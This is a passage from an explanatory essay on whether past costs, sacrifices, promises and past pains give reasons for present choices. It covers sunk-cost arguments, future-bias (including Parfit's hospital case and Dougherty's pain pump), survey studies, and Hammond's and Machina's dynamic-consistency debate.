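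According to Doody, people have good reason to hide such misfortunes. We choose partners who seem reliable, and since we usually know little about how they made their decisions, we judge them by the results. He suggests that social evolution has made people want this useful concealment for its own sake, just as the taste for sweetness evolved because sugar provides energy but also makes people enjoy artificial sweeteners. In several experiments he cites, people were more likely to keep investing in a failing project if they felt responsible for starting it. This fits his explanation, though he accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive and that rival explanations may fit it too. He also accepts that the textbooks are right about anyone whose main aim is to make as much money as possible.

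One might object that people who act on this desire are not honouring sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be sensible to go to the opera, but the reason would be to avoid the explosion. Doody replies that his account ties the reason for going much more closely to the past cost, because having paid for the ticket is what makes staying at home look like a failure. Still, the reason he describes depends on what an audience can now believe about the past, even if you are the only audience. If everyone, including you, wrongly believed that you had bought the ticket, you would have the same reason to go.

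### Sacrifices made in vain

The philosopher Thomas Kelly made a different argument in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). Suppose a group of researchers gave up years of their lives to develop a vaccine and died before finishing it. If you complete their work, their efforts will have helped to save lives. Otherwise, those efforts may have been in vain. Kelly says that preventing others' efforts from having been in vain redeems them, and he thinks it can be reasonable to prefer an action partly for that reason.

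*The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020) summarizes Kelly's paper, which argues that past sacrifices can matter for more than prediction. Kelly imagines a person who already knows how every available action will turn out. This person doesn't need to know past costs to predict the future. But if they care about redeeming sacrifices, they still need to know who sacrificed what to tell which actions would redeem them. They may then choose a redeeming action even if another would have slightly better results.

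Later events can change the significance of a past event without changing the event itself. In an example Kauppinen takes from the philosopher Arthur Danto, an observer in 1618 who knew everything that was happening could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description became true only through later events. In the same way, whether the researchers' work was wasted may depend on what you do now.

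Kelly presents defenders of the orthodox view with a dilemma. If they define honouring sunk costs broadly, as being more inclined to continue with something after investing in it, the behaviour is common but not always irrational, because it includes redeeming sacrifices. If they define it narrowly, to exclude anyone with an independent preference for finishing what has been started, it may always be irrational, but the standard examples no longer count. One such example is the argument that the United States should have kept fighting in Vietnam because of the lives already lost. Under the narrow definition, people who argued this way count as trying to redeem those deaths rather than honouring sunk costs. One can still object that they gave the dead too much weight against the people who would die next, but that is a different objection from calling their reasoning a fallacy.

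Olivola (2018) takes the opposite view of other people's sunk costs. He asks readers to imagine discarding a sweater that an aunt has invested a great deal in, and argues that honouring such an investment is clearly irrational if the other person cannot observe the decision, because it cannot make them feel any better. This is a good objection if the aim is to spare someone's feelings, but it does not apply to the vaccine researchers, who cannot feel anything and whose aim was to produce a vaccine.

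Weatherson's harder objection is that Kelly needs a fuller theory of which past actions deserve to be redeemed. His example is the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Few people would think this expense was worth redeeming.

Kauppinen offers part of such a theory. He argues that our lives go better when our efforts contribute to worthwhile aims, and that success or failure matters more when we have worked hard and skilfully. Buying a concert ticket hardly counts as pursuing an aim, so there is almost nothing to redeem. In his main example, Kathy, a biologist, has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's genetically modified cattle feed. She now has job offers from a university and from the company, both equally good for her future. If she joins the company, it will quickly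 reverse what she achieved. Anyone in her position would have a moral reason to refuse. Kauppinen thinks that Kathy also has a self-interested reason, because accepting would make her own work fail. He adds that she would still have this reason if a pill were going to erase the campaign from her memory and everyone else's. This separates his view from Doody's, since Kathy would have nobody to impress, but it requires us to accept that a failure she never learns about can be bad for her.

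A reason that seems to come from the past may only be a present preference about it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson discussed a couple who have devoted their lives to running a restaurant as an alternative to mass-produced food, and for whom giving it up would mean selling out. Callahan (2013), in *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs*, quotes an objection to her treatment of the case. According to the objection, a couple who had just inherited the restaurant and valued such places equally would face the same future payoffs, so the two couples should weigh their options in the same way. The founders don't want their life story to be that of successful sell-outs, and Callahan counts this wish as a forward-looking reason.

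The founders have this wish now, and it concerns how their lives will turn out, but whether they would be selling out depends on what they did before. The heirs cannot undo a life's work that they never had. So the founders and the heirs may rank the same options differently because their pasts differ. If the founders learned that they had never really worked for the cause, their reason would disappear. Doody's reason, by contrast, would remain even if it rested on a false belief, as long as people held that belief.

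Kelly says that no particular preference is irrational in itself. If so, wanting to redeem a sacrifice isn't irrational in itself, but this doesn't show that people who lack that desire have a reason to redeem one. Showing that the researchers' deaths give a reason to anyone who could finish the vaccine would require a claim about what is valuable whether or not people care about it.

Past costs can also count against continuing. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar (2018) considers someone who pursues a good cause by harming others. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is worth at most 10 units of harm. The person has already caused 8 units without making any progress, and could now succeed by causing 5 more. If only future harm counts, they may continue, since 5 is less than 10. But the same reasoning would apply after every failure, so the total harm would have no limit. If total harm counts,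 they must stop, since the total would reach 13, although a newcomer would be allowed to cause the same 5 units for the same result. Both answers are uncomfortable, and the usual advice to ignore sunk costs is much less obvious when those costs are harms to other people.

### Desires that a person no longer has

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, but who no longer wants to be one. It seems odd to say that this person should write poems now because of that old desire. But anyone who believes that a person's good consists in fulfilling their desires, and that every part of a life matters equally, needs to explain why a strong desire should lose its force just because it is in the past.

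They can explain this easily for desires that are conditional on their own persistence. If you want to go swimming this evening, you probably want to go only if you still feel like it then. If you don't, staying on the shore doesn't frustrate your earlier desire. The young poet, however, wanted to write poetry even if the wish to do so later faded.

Doody describes two versions of the opera case. In one, you buy the ticket because you want to become an opera-goer, and you want your future self to attend whether or not they feel like it. In the other, you buy it only to give yourself the option. If you then lose interest in opera, staying home is what you originally wanted to do in that case. Doody thinks people may feel pressure to go in both versions, which suggests the pressure does not come only from loyalty to an earlier desire.

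Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), gave the example of a child who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride but no longer wants to when the day comes. Brandt concluded that because desires change so much, fulfilling as many of them as possible is not a workable account of what is good for someone, and he preferred an account based on happiness. R. M. Hare kept to preferences in *Moral Thinking* (1981), but chose to set aside any preference about a time other than when the person has it. On his view, my present desires about the present count, and so do the desires I will have next year about next year, but my childhood desire about my fiftieth birthday does not, even if it was unconditional.

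Hare's restriction gives the right answer about the roller coaster, but following present desires does not always produce a decision. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist discusses a person who will prefer to be single if they marry and will prefer to be married if they stay single. This case makes it harder to dismiss past desires on the ground that present desires are enough to decide what to do, though it does not show that past desires have any authority.

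Dale Dorsey defends a role for the past that is limited to projects. As Kauppinen describes his argument, someone who starts knitting a sweater relies on their future self to finish it, and expects that future self to respect their present effort. But they are also the future self that their past self relied on to finish earlier projects. If they give those projects no weight, they expect cooperation from their future self that they refuse to give their past self.

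Kauppinen objects that Dorsey treats the knitter's past and present selves as separate when discussing cooperation, but as one person when discussing what she owes herself. Ignoring a separate earlier self may be unkind but cannot be imprudent, and if the two selves are one person, there is no puzzle about why she should care about her own efforts. Kauppinen's second point seems too quick, because someone who has lost all interest in sweaters can still ask how finishing this one would benefit her, even though the earlier efforts were hers.

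Kauppinen's own view depends on the difference between wanting something and working for it. He agrees that the childhood wish for a roller-coaster ride gives the adult no reason to go. But suppose you wrote a collection of poems, gave up trying to publish it, and no longer care. If a friend now persuades a publisher to take an interest, Kauppinen thinks this is in one respect good for you, because your work will finally have achieved its purpose. His view would therefore have different implications for Parfit's former poet depending on whether they had only dreamed of writing or had finished a manuscript that was never published.

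### Promises, gratitude and repair

Some apparent reasons from the past do not depend on what the person acting wants or used to want. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed duties that rest on earlier acts: keeping our promises, making up for the wrongs we have done and showing gratitude to people who have helped us.

All three reasons seem to remain even when acting on them would have no good effects, which makes a forward-looking account of them difficult. Such effects are real. Breaking promises makes people trust each other less, thanking people encourages them to help again, and making wrongdoers pay gives everyone a reason to take care. These effects may explain why societies have such practices at all.

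Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001, and the other consequences would be equally good. If only results mattered, you would have to break the promise. Ross thought it clear that you would not have to, although a large enough benefit might justify it. A secret promise to a dying person raises the same problem for that view, because nobody else will ever know whether you kept it.

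A defender of the forward-looking account could reply that we do better if people keep even their secret promises. Doody similarly argues that a community whose members refuse to lie will cooperate better than one whose members lie whenever they think they can get away with it. This is a good argument for teaching people to be honest and reliable. But like Nozick's defence of sunk costs, it concerns the benefits of a disposition, and it does not explain why this particular promise should matter to the person at the graveside.

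Gratitude is difficult to reduce to incentives because thanking people in order to get more help looks like bargaining. Suppose you have one free seat in your car and two people need a lift equally badly, one of whom once pulled you out of a river. If taking either would have the same effects from now on, then on a purely forward-looking account you have no more reason to take one than the other, but most people would feel they had some reason to choose the rescuer. That reason may be weaker than the one a promise would give, since the rescuer could not demand the seat.

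Repair usually combines a present problem with a past wrong. If a boy breaks a neighbour's window, the hole lets in the rain, and anyone who could mend it has some reason to do so. The boy has a further reason because he broke it. This reason seems to persist even if another neighbour replaces the glass first, since the boy still ought to apologise and offer to pay. A rule that makes people pay for what they break may be justified by the care it encourages, but that isn't the whole point of the rule. Charging an innocent child whom everyone believed to be guilty would encourage the same care, yet it would be unfair because that child didn't break the window.

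A committed consequentialist, who believes that only results can justify an action, will not accept these judgements as evidence. John Quiggin, an economist commenting on Weatherson's post, suggested that the arguments about sunk costs correspond almost one to one with the arguments about consequentialism. Weatherson was not entirely convinced, because many opponents of consequentialism recommend choosing a course of action and sticking to it, but few recommend using past costs to make a new decision. Someone can therefore believe that promises are binding without believing that people ought to use unwanted tickets.

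### The order of events in a life

David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not simply the sum of how well it goes at each moment. A life whose four stages have values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has the same total as one with those values in reverse, but many people think the life that improves is better.

Velleman thinks the upward slope matters because of how the events are related. He compares two people who have each had ten years of unhappy marriage. One leaves and finds happiness with somebody new, while the other works through the problems and becomes equally happy with the same partner. He thinks the second life may be better because the difficult years become the foundation of a happy marriage, whereas for the first person they were just a loss. If the value of a life depends on such relations, past well-being can affect which option is better, even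 though it is the same whichever option we choose. A person without those ten years would have no corresponding reason to prefer one kind of happiness to the other.

One objection is that we may not be imagining the lives as described. People tend to look back with satisfaction if their lives have improved and with regret if their lives have got worse, so we may be counting these feelings twice, since the totals already include them. Kauppinen tries to rule this out with his examples. In one, Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can choose between helping immigrants and helping young people, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. He would be equally happy and do equal good in either job, and Kauppinen allows us to suppose that he will take a pill to forget his addiction if that helps to exclude his later feelings. Kauppinen still thinks Jerry has a reason to work with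 the young people, because it would put his worst years to some use.

Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, also starts from the idea that one can salvage a bad episode without changing what happened. Jerry would be giving his past a new purpose rather than completing an old project, since he had no such project when he was drinking. Being able to choose a new purpose later makes it easier to redeem a bad episode, but it also makes it easier to deceive oneself. The philosopher Gilbert Harman observed that people often adopt new aims so that they can see their past efforts as useful. Kauppinen's requirement that the aim be worthwhile excludes some of these aims. It also excludes staying in a hopeless relationship to justify the years already spent on it, because staying would not make those years worth anything.

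Many of these examples involve options that are otherwise equal. Such examples are a good way to test whether the past matters at all, but they show only that it can break a tie. They don't establish how much future happiness, if any, Jerry should give up to redeem his addiction.

### Which reasons are about the past itself

We can separate these cases by changing only what happened in the past and keeping everything from now on the same, including people's memories, beliefs and feelings. Nozick's reason for attending the concert would be unaffected, because the habit would be just as useful. Doody's would also be unaffected, because a false belief that you bought the ticket would have the same effect. These reasons are about the present and future, and usually happen to involve a past event. A desire that was conditional on its own persistence gives no reason once it has expired.

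The reasons that Kelly, Kauppinen and Velleman describe depend on what actually happened. If the researchers never worked on the vaccine, finishing it redeems nothing, even if everyone believes it does. On Kelly's account, though, the past matters only to someone who cares about redeeming it. Kauppinen and Velleman make the stronger claim that a person's past can affect what is good for them, which depends on a disputed view of well-being.

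Promises, gratitude and repair are the strongest candidates for reasons about the past itself. They depend on what really happened, and they apply even to people who would prefer to forget it. One can describe them as present facts by saying that the promisee has a right now, or that the boy who broke the window has a debt now. But that description puts a record of the past into the present, like the running total that designers add to an agent's state. Two people whose situations are otherwise identical will still have different reasons if only one of them made the promise.

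## Is it rational to care less about the past than about the future?

Temporal neutrality is the view that when a good or harm occurs does not in itself affect how much it matters. On this view, an hour of pain matters as much once it is over as it did while it lasted. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a difference in time alone gives no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of experience than another. David Brink, in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2011), describes the view as equal concern for all parts of a person's life.

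The words "in itself" allow some preferences about timing. A neutral person may prefer dinner tonight to a voucher for next year, since the restaurant might close. They may also agree with Velleman that a life is better if it improves over time. This preference concerns the order of events, and it stays the same as the person moves through life. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, therefore treats neutrality as indifference to one's own present position in time.

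People depart from neutrality in two main ways. Near bias is caring more about what will happen soon than about what will happen later. Future-bias is caring less about a good or harm because it is past. According to Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Events*, philosophers have traditionally held that near bias is irrational but future-bias is permissible or even required.

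### The hospital case

The best-known case for future-bias comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In Moller's version (*Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of Their Occurrence*, 2002), you wake up in a hospital that gives patients drugs to make them forget their painful operations. The nurse knows that you are one of two patients but can't remember which. Either you have already had a ten-hour operation, or you are about to have a one-hour operation. Parfit expected most people to hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation, even though it would mean ten times as much pain.

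We can measure someone's future-bias by p, the weight they give to an hour of past pain when an hour of future pain has a weight of 1. A neutral person has a p of 1 and hopes for the short operation. Anyone with a p below 0.1 hopes for the long one, because ten past hours count for less than one future hour. Parfit said he regarded his own past suffering with complete indifference, which would make his p zero. Chris Heathwood thinks it reasonable to prefer any amount of past pain to even the slightest future pain.

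Future-bias makes your preferences change as time passes, even if you learn nothing new. On the day before either operation could happen, you would hope for the one-hour operation rather than the ten-hour one. Two days later, when the long operation would be over and the short one still to come, you would hope you had had the long one.

### Why equal weight usually changes nothing

The patient in the hospital has no choice to make and can only hope. In most choices, past pain is the same whichever option you take, so it cancels, just as past rewards cancel for an agent that maximises its total reward. If you must choose between a follow-up treatment with two hours of pain and one with three, you will choose the one with two, whether you care equally about past and future pain or only about future pain.

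Temporal neutrality therefore gives the past the same weight as the future, but does not by itself require anyone to act differently. For example, you would have reason to seek extra pleasure tomorrow to make up for a bad day yesterday only if you had a further preference, such as wanting your good and bad days to balance.

Moller concludes that future-bias affects attitudes, not actions, since nobody can choose the worse of two options just because it is in the past. If he is right, future-bias can never lead to a bad decision, but its critics have looked for cases where it does.

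### The patient who takes both pills

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, imagines a patient who learns on Monday that she will have one of two equally likely courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late course involves three hours on Thursday. She will have amnesia after any operation, so on Wednesday she still won't know which course she is on. She is future-biased, and risk-averse in the sense that she will always accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

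On Monday she can take a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes it because it halves the difference in pain between the courses, though it adds a minute on average. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer counts for her, so she hopes to be on the early course. She can then take a second pill, which adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain on the early course and removes 30 on the late one. She takes it too, because it narrows the difference in remaining pain without adding any on average.

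| Minutes of pain the patient counts | Early course | Late course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, with no pill | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Monday, with the first pill | 271 | 211 | 60 |
| Wednesday, after the first pill | 31 | 211 | 180 |
| Wednesday, with both pills | 61 | 181 | 120 |

Including Tuesday's pain, the early course now totals 301 minutes and the late course 181. Either way, she has an extra minute of pain and no benefit. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump", by analogy with a person whose circular preferences let a trader pump money out of them. A neutral patient with the same dislike of risk would take only the first pill, because on Wednesday she would still be comparing totals of 271 and 211 minutes, and the second pill would widen that gap.

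The future-biased patient cannot avoid taking both pills by reasoning that two are worse than none, because she never decides about both at once. On each day she prefers to take that day's pill, whatever she does about the other one. Dougherty compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best from their own point of view and end up with a result both like less than another they could have reached.

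One reply is that the patient is unlucky rather than irrational, since she would be fine if she could commit on Monday to refusing Wednesday's pill. Dougherty points out that the same reply would excuse someone with circular preferences. Another reply is that people often change their preferences without being irrational, as when a young liberal becomes a middle-aged conservative. Dougherty answers that the conservative no longer endorses the old views, whereas a future-biased person endorses both Monday's and Wednesday's preferences.

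It is unclear what "endorses" means here. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, a survey of these debates, Podgorski (2025) argues that it cannot mean wanting to have the preference. On Monday, the patient has good reason to hope that she will wake up neutral on Wednesday, because she would then refuse the second pill. Nor can it just mean believing that the preference is rational, since someone might reasonably believe that an exploitable preference is rational. Without a suitable account of endorsement, this patient is hard to distinguish from the former liberal.

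Even if the patient is irrational, the problem may be her attitude to risk. Greene and Sullivan, who also reject future-bias, think that risk aversion about pain is a mistake. They say that someone who prefers a guaranteed pain to an even chance of double that pain or none must be treating the double pain as more than twice as bad. Podgorski replies that such a person may judge the pains accurately and simply dislike gambling.

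Each attitude may also be acceptable on its own, with only the combination being irrational. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023) agrees that nobody can rationally combine the two, but this claim is weaker than Dougherty's conclusion. Dougherty would want to know what is special about the combination. He tentatively concludes that future-bias is at fault, though he doubts that anyone could remain neutral as the dentist's drill approaches.

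The argument in Dougherty's 2015 paper doesn't involve risk. He argues that our exchange rate between pain and other kinds of goods must stay the same after the pain is over. For example, you might think beforehand that finishing a novel is worth exactly 50 hours of pain. If past pain counts for nothing but the finished novel still counts in full, you will later think it would have been worth 500 hours of pain. A defender of future-bias can accept this change and say that the exchange rate only had to be right when you were deciding whether to write the novel.

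### Regret and arbitrariness

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, in *Against Time Bias* (2015), argue that the hybrid view is untenable and that anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too. In one of their arguments, Jack wins a meal at a fine restaurant and can have it on any night of the week. Every night would be equally good, so he chooses Monday. On Tuesday he wishes the meal were still to come and regrets his choice. He would have felt the same after any night except the last.

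Greene and Sullivan think that a fully informed person may rationally choose options they know they will never regret over ones they know they will regret. Suppose Jack is future-biased, so he cares less about past pleasures than future ones, and he can choose which night to have a meal. The principle then implies that he may rationally put the meal off until the last possible night, even if the food will be much worse by then. Greene and Sullivan find this absurd and blame his future-bias.

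Podgorski objects that Jack would immediately regret choosing the worse meal, while both meals were still ahead of him. If the meals are equally good, waiting for the last night doesn't seem foolish. He also doubts that avoiding regret should outweigh everything else, and uses a case from Richard Pettigrew to explain why. A cafeteria offers you a choice of two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. You can avoid regret only by choosing the second menu, which means eating something you hate.

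The other main argument against future-bias is that it is arbitrary. Rational preferences should not depend on arbitrary differences, and whether a pain is past or future seems arbitrary, much like whether it happens to your left or your right. Podgorski gives the example of Garfield, who especially dislikes pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have surgery without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels no different on Mondays.

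Followers of David Hume can reject this argument because they deny that our basic preferences need reasons, but then they can't criticise Garfield either. Defenders of future-bias who want to criticise Garfield have to find something about the past that makes it matter less.

Some philosophers try to justify future-bias by arguing that time really passes, so past pain is over in a way that future pain is not. But the main theories on which time passes don't support the asymmetry. Presentism holds that only the present exists, which makes past and future pain equally unreal. The growing block theory holds that the past and present exist and the future does not, so past pain should matter more, if anything. A "shrinking block" theory, in which the future exists and the past does not, would fit better, but almost nobody believes it.

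Podgorski adds a case in which a patient can have a painful one-hour operation tomorrow or travel in a time machine to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. Few people would choose the time machine just because the pain would happen in the past. They seem to care about whether they still have to go through the pain, not about its date.

Karhu (2022) proposes that we may care more about our future selves because their experiences depend on ours, while ours do not depend on theirs. The asymmetry is real, but Podgorski doubts that it justifies greater concern. A teacher's beliefs shape her students' beliefs, just as her own teachers shaped hers, but this doesn't give her a reason to care more about her students than about her teachers.

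The charge of arbitrariness also may not be enough to show that future-bias is irrational. Most people think it reasonable to care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, although the only difference is whose pain it is. Caspar Hare has compared this bias towards oneself with the bias towards the future. In *Time – The Emotional Asymmetry* (2013), he notes that most of us are at least somewhat future-biased. Parfit hoped to weaken the bias towards oneself too, so he might have welcomed the comparison, but readers who think that bias is reasonable need a further argument against future-bias.

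Heathwood defends caring less about the past by distinguishing what is good for you from what it makes sense for you to want. An operation is just as bad for you after it happens as before, but the attitude it makes sense to have towards it changes. So you can agree that the ten-hour operation would make your life worse overall and still reasonably hope that you have had it. A neutralist who thinks prudence means always preferring whatever is best for your life as a whole will reject this, but Heathwood denies that principle.

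Dale Dorsey and Samuel Scheffler have also defended future-bias. Dorsey thinks our past projects give us reasons now, but that past pain gives us almost none. Podgorski finds no convincing argument that future-bias is rationally required, and thinks its defenders can hope to show only that it is permissible.

### When a present choice bears on past pain

A common explanation for future-bias is that worrying about tomorrow's pain may help us avoid it, but we cannot change the past. Christopher Suhler and Craig Callender, in *Thank Goodness that Argument is Over* (2012), use evolutionary theory and psychology to explain the asymmetry. Antti Kauppinen argued in 2018 that future-bias is reasonable only because it does not affect our choices.

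Our inability to control the past is a weak justification for caring less about it, because we cannot control much of the future either. If an earthquake will injure you whatever you do, you would still rather it were in the past. The explanation may be that future-bias is a rule of thumb that serves us well because most of the things we can affect are in the future.

Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, describes a thought experiment in which a person must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future. In Podgorski's version, a demon has given a man called Tim so many equal electric shocks over several days that Tim has lost count. The demon now offers him one more. If Tim accepts, the demon will send a message back in time with orders to give him 10,000 shocks. If he refuses, the demon will order 10,005.

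If Tim is neutral, he will accept, because 10,001 shocks are better than 10,005. If he is future-biased with p below 0.2, he will refuse, because five past shocks count for less than one future shock. Past shocks don't cancel here because their number depends on what Tim does.

Podgorski uses this case to build a pain pump that doesn't rely on risk aversion. On the first day, the demon offers to make Tim's next three shocks painless if he takes two extra painful ones at the end. Tim agrees, since two is fewer than three. If he later refuses the final shock, he will have had 10,004 painful shocks, compared with 10,001 if he had rejected the first offer and accepted the final shock.

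These cases require a time machine, which could be impossible, so some people may not trust their judgement about them. Tarsney also gives a version without one, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice before you make it. Suppose the demon gave Tim 10,000 shocks if it predicted that he would accept the final one and 10,005 if it predicted that he would refuse. Tim's choice cannot now change the number of shocks he received, but it is evidence of what that number was.

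Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should affect a decision. Causal decision theory tells Tim to compare what his options would bring about. The past shocks are then the same either way, so he should refuse the final one however much he cares about the past. Evidential decision theory tells him to choose the option that would be the best news. If the demon's predictions are right with probability q, then accepting is better news when

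5p(2q − 1) > 1

because accepting costs one future shock and lowers the expected number of past shocks by 5(2q − 1). A neutral Tim accepts if the demon is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the demon is always right, anyone with a p above 0.2 accepts. Future-bias can therefore affect what an evidential decision theorist does without any time travel.

Tarsney finds it reasonable for Tim to refuse the shock even in the time-travel case. He concludes that future-bias can't be justified as a useful rule of thumb tied to what we can affect, because it still seems reasonable when we can affect the past. Moller's claim needs a qualification, but it matters little in ordinary life, where nobody can send orders back in time and people rarely meet a predictor whose forecasts have already determined how much they have suffered.

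### What people prefer

Psychologists have studied whether people are as future-biased as Parfit supposed. Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, in *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008), asked participants to imagine receiving or paying compensation for an event either in the past or equally far in the future. Participants asked for more, and offered more, for future events. The difference held when separate groups judged the past and future events, but disappeared when the same people judged both. Caruso and colleagues infer that participants considered the difference irrational. They also found that thinking about future events produced stronger feelings, which helped explain the higher amounts.

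A demand for compensation is only indirect evidence of future-bias, since people may ask for more because they are unsure how bad a future event will be. In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, Caruso, Latham and Miller consider whether future-bias and the temporal value asymmetry are the same thing. In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate varied the size and timing of payoffs and found systematic reversals of the usual preference for future events over past ones.

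Later studies asked about preferences more directly. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports that Lee and colleagues (2020) found most children and adults to be future-biased when the past and future pleasures or pains were equal. When the researchers raised the number of past pleasures or pains from one to two, most of the children and about half of the adults switched their preference. Those who switched must have a p of at least 0.5, and so should hope for the one-hour operation in Parfit's case. By contrast, in *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues describe future-bias about pain as robust, since people prefer more past pain to less future pain.

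In *Future bias in action*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested whether people care more about the past when they can affect it. They recruited 1,462 US residents online, and each read one version of a story like Tim's, in which aliens had given the reader thousands of shocks. The researchers analysed the responses of the 743 who answered every question and passed a comprehension check.

Some participants chose whether to accept a final shock, and their choice determined, through time travel, how many past shocks they had. Others said which of two fixed schedules they would rather be on. Avoiding one future shock meant either one or 100 extra past shocks. Some participants said what they would choose or hope for, and others said which option was better. The table gives the percentage who favoured avoiding the future shock.

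| | What they would choose or hope for | Which option is better |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, 1 extra past shock | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Choice, 100 extra past shocks | 60.0 | 40.2 |
| Preference only, 1 extra past shock | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| Preference only, 100 extra past shocks | 69.0 | 66.3 |

Participants were significantly less future-biased when they could affect the past. On a seven-point scale where 4 was the midpoint and higher numbers meant more future-bias, the average was 4.25 for choices and 5.07 for mere preferences. This counts against Dorsey's claim that access to the past would make little difference. It also counts against Kauppinen's claim that people are neutral when they have an active choice, since 60 per cent would still have accepted 100 past shocks to avoid the final one.

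If those participants valued every shock equally, their p would have to be below 0.01. But 100 more shocks may not seem like many to someone who has already had 10,000, so the participants may care more about the past than this figure suggests. Latham and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have found it hard to imagine being able to change the past.

Surveys can test factual claims that philosophers use as premises in arguments about future-bias, but they can't settle whether it is rational, because a common attitude may still be a mistake. Parfit and others suggested that people are future-biased about their own pain but not about other people's, and some critics argued from this that future-bias is not a proper response to the pain being past. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson found future-bias only when people considered themselves. But Greene and colleagues (2021) found no difference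 between people's own experiences and other people's, and concluded that the claim cannot support an argument against future-bias.

Surveys can also affect how much we should trust our reactions to the hospital case. Latham and colleagues suggest that future-bias may respond partly to reasons, since it weakened when participants had a practical reason to consider the past. The same result could help a critic of future-bias, because if people feel relieved that a pain is over partly because they can no longer do anything about it, their relief is poor evidence that past pain matters less.

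## Does consistent choice over time require ignoring what is finished?

Dougherty's patient suffers extra pain because her preferences on Wednesday lead her to undo what she chose on Monday. Decision theorists use cases with a similar structure to defend separability, the condition that people seem to violate when they honour sunk costs. They argue that people who violate it will abandon their own plans, or even pay to reverse them. If they are right, people have a practical reason to ignore the past, whatever value they place on it.

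### Looking only at the branches ahead

The economist Peter Hammond published the best-known version of this argument in 1988 as *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. He explains it using decision trees in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). Some branching points, or nodes, in a tree are choices and others are chance events with known probabilities. Every path through the tree ends in a consequence.

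Hammond sets three conditions on a rule for choosing in such trees. It should cover every finite tree. It should be consistent, which means recommending the same choice at a node whether we consider the whole tree or only the part that starts at that node. Hammond calls this condition almost tautological, because someone who has reached a node faces only the branches ahead. The third condition, which he calls consequentialism, is that two trees offering the same possible consequences with the same probabilities should lead to the same results, however the choices are arranged.

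Hammond shows that these conditions imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom. If small changes in probability also never cause sudden jumps in behaviour, the person must maximise expected utility.

Suppose Ana prefers a certain £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. The economist Maurice Allais made preferences of this kind famous. They violate independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four.

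Suppose Ana enters a draw that eliminates three entrants in four, and the survivors choose between the certain £3,000 and the gamble. Before the draw, planning to gamble gives her a 20 per cent chance of £4,000, and planning to take the money gives her a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. She therefore plans to gamble. But if she survives and looks only at what lies ahead, she will abandon her plan and take the £3,000, even though nothing unexpected has happened. To avoid this while still looking only ahead, she would have to rank both pairs the same way, as independence requires.

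The argument implies that Ana should ignore the risk of elimination she survived, but not that she should ignore everything in the past. In Hammond's trees, a consequence covers everything relevant that happened along the path, including any rewards already received. The agent with a target of 20 can therefore satisfy all of Hammond's conditions even though its past scores affect its choices, because different past scores make the remaining branches lead to different totals. The memorylessness condition on rewards is an additional requirement that doesn't follow from Hammond's conditions.

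Hammond even allows an earlier resolution to count, provided that keeping or breaking it is part of the consequence. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if we can always add to the consequences in this way. He would rather debate which consequences matter than whether consequences are all that matter. In a 2022 restatement, he derives the same axioms from the aim of avoiding consequences one could foresee regretting.

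### The parent and the coin

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Mark Machina objected that the argument assumes a form of the separability it is supposed to establish. He imagined a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. The coin favours her daughter. Her son then says she should toss it again, because she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat and can still toss the coin, but most parents would tell him that he has had his chance.

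The mother's options are the same as they were before the toss. If only those options mattered, she would have to keep tossing, and neither child would ever get the treat. But the first toss has already given her son a fair chance, so she can now give the treat to her daughter without being unfair.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote Machina's principle that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. On this view, Ana can keep to her plan to gamble because the risk of elimination was part of what she chose. But her case is less persuasive than the mother's, because it is harder to say why having escaped one risk should make her more willing to take another.

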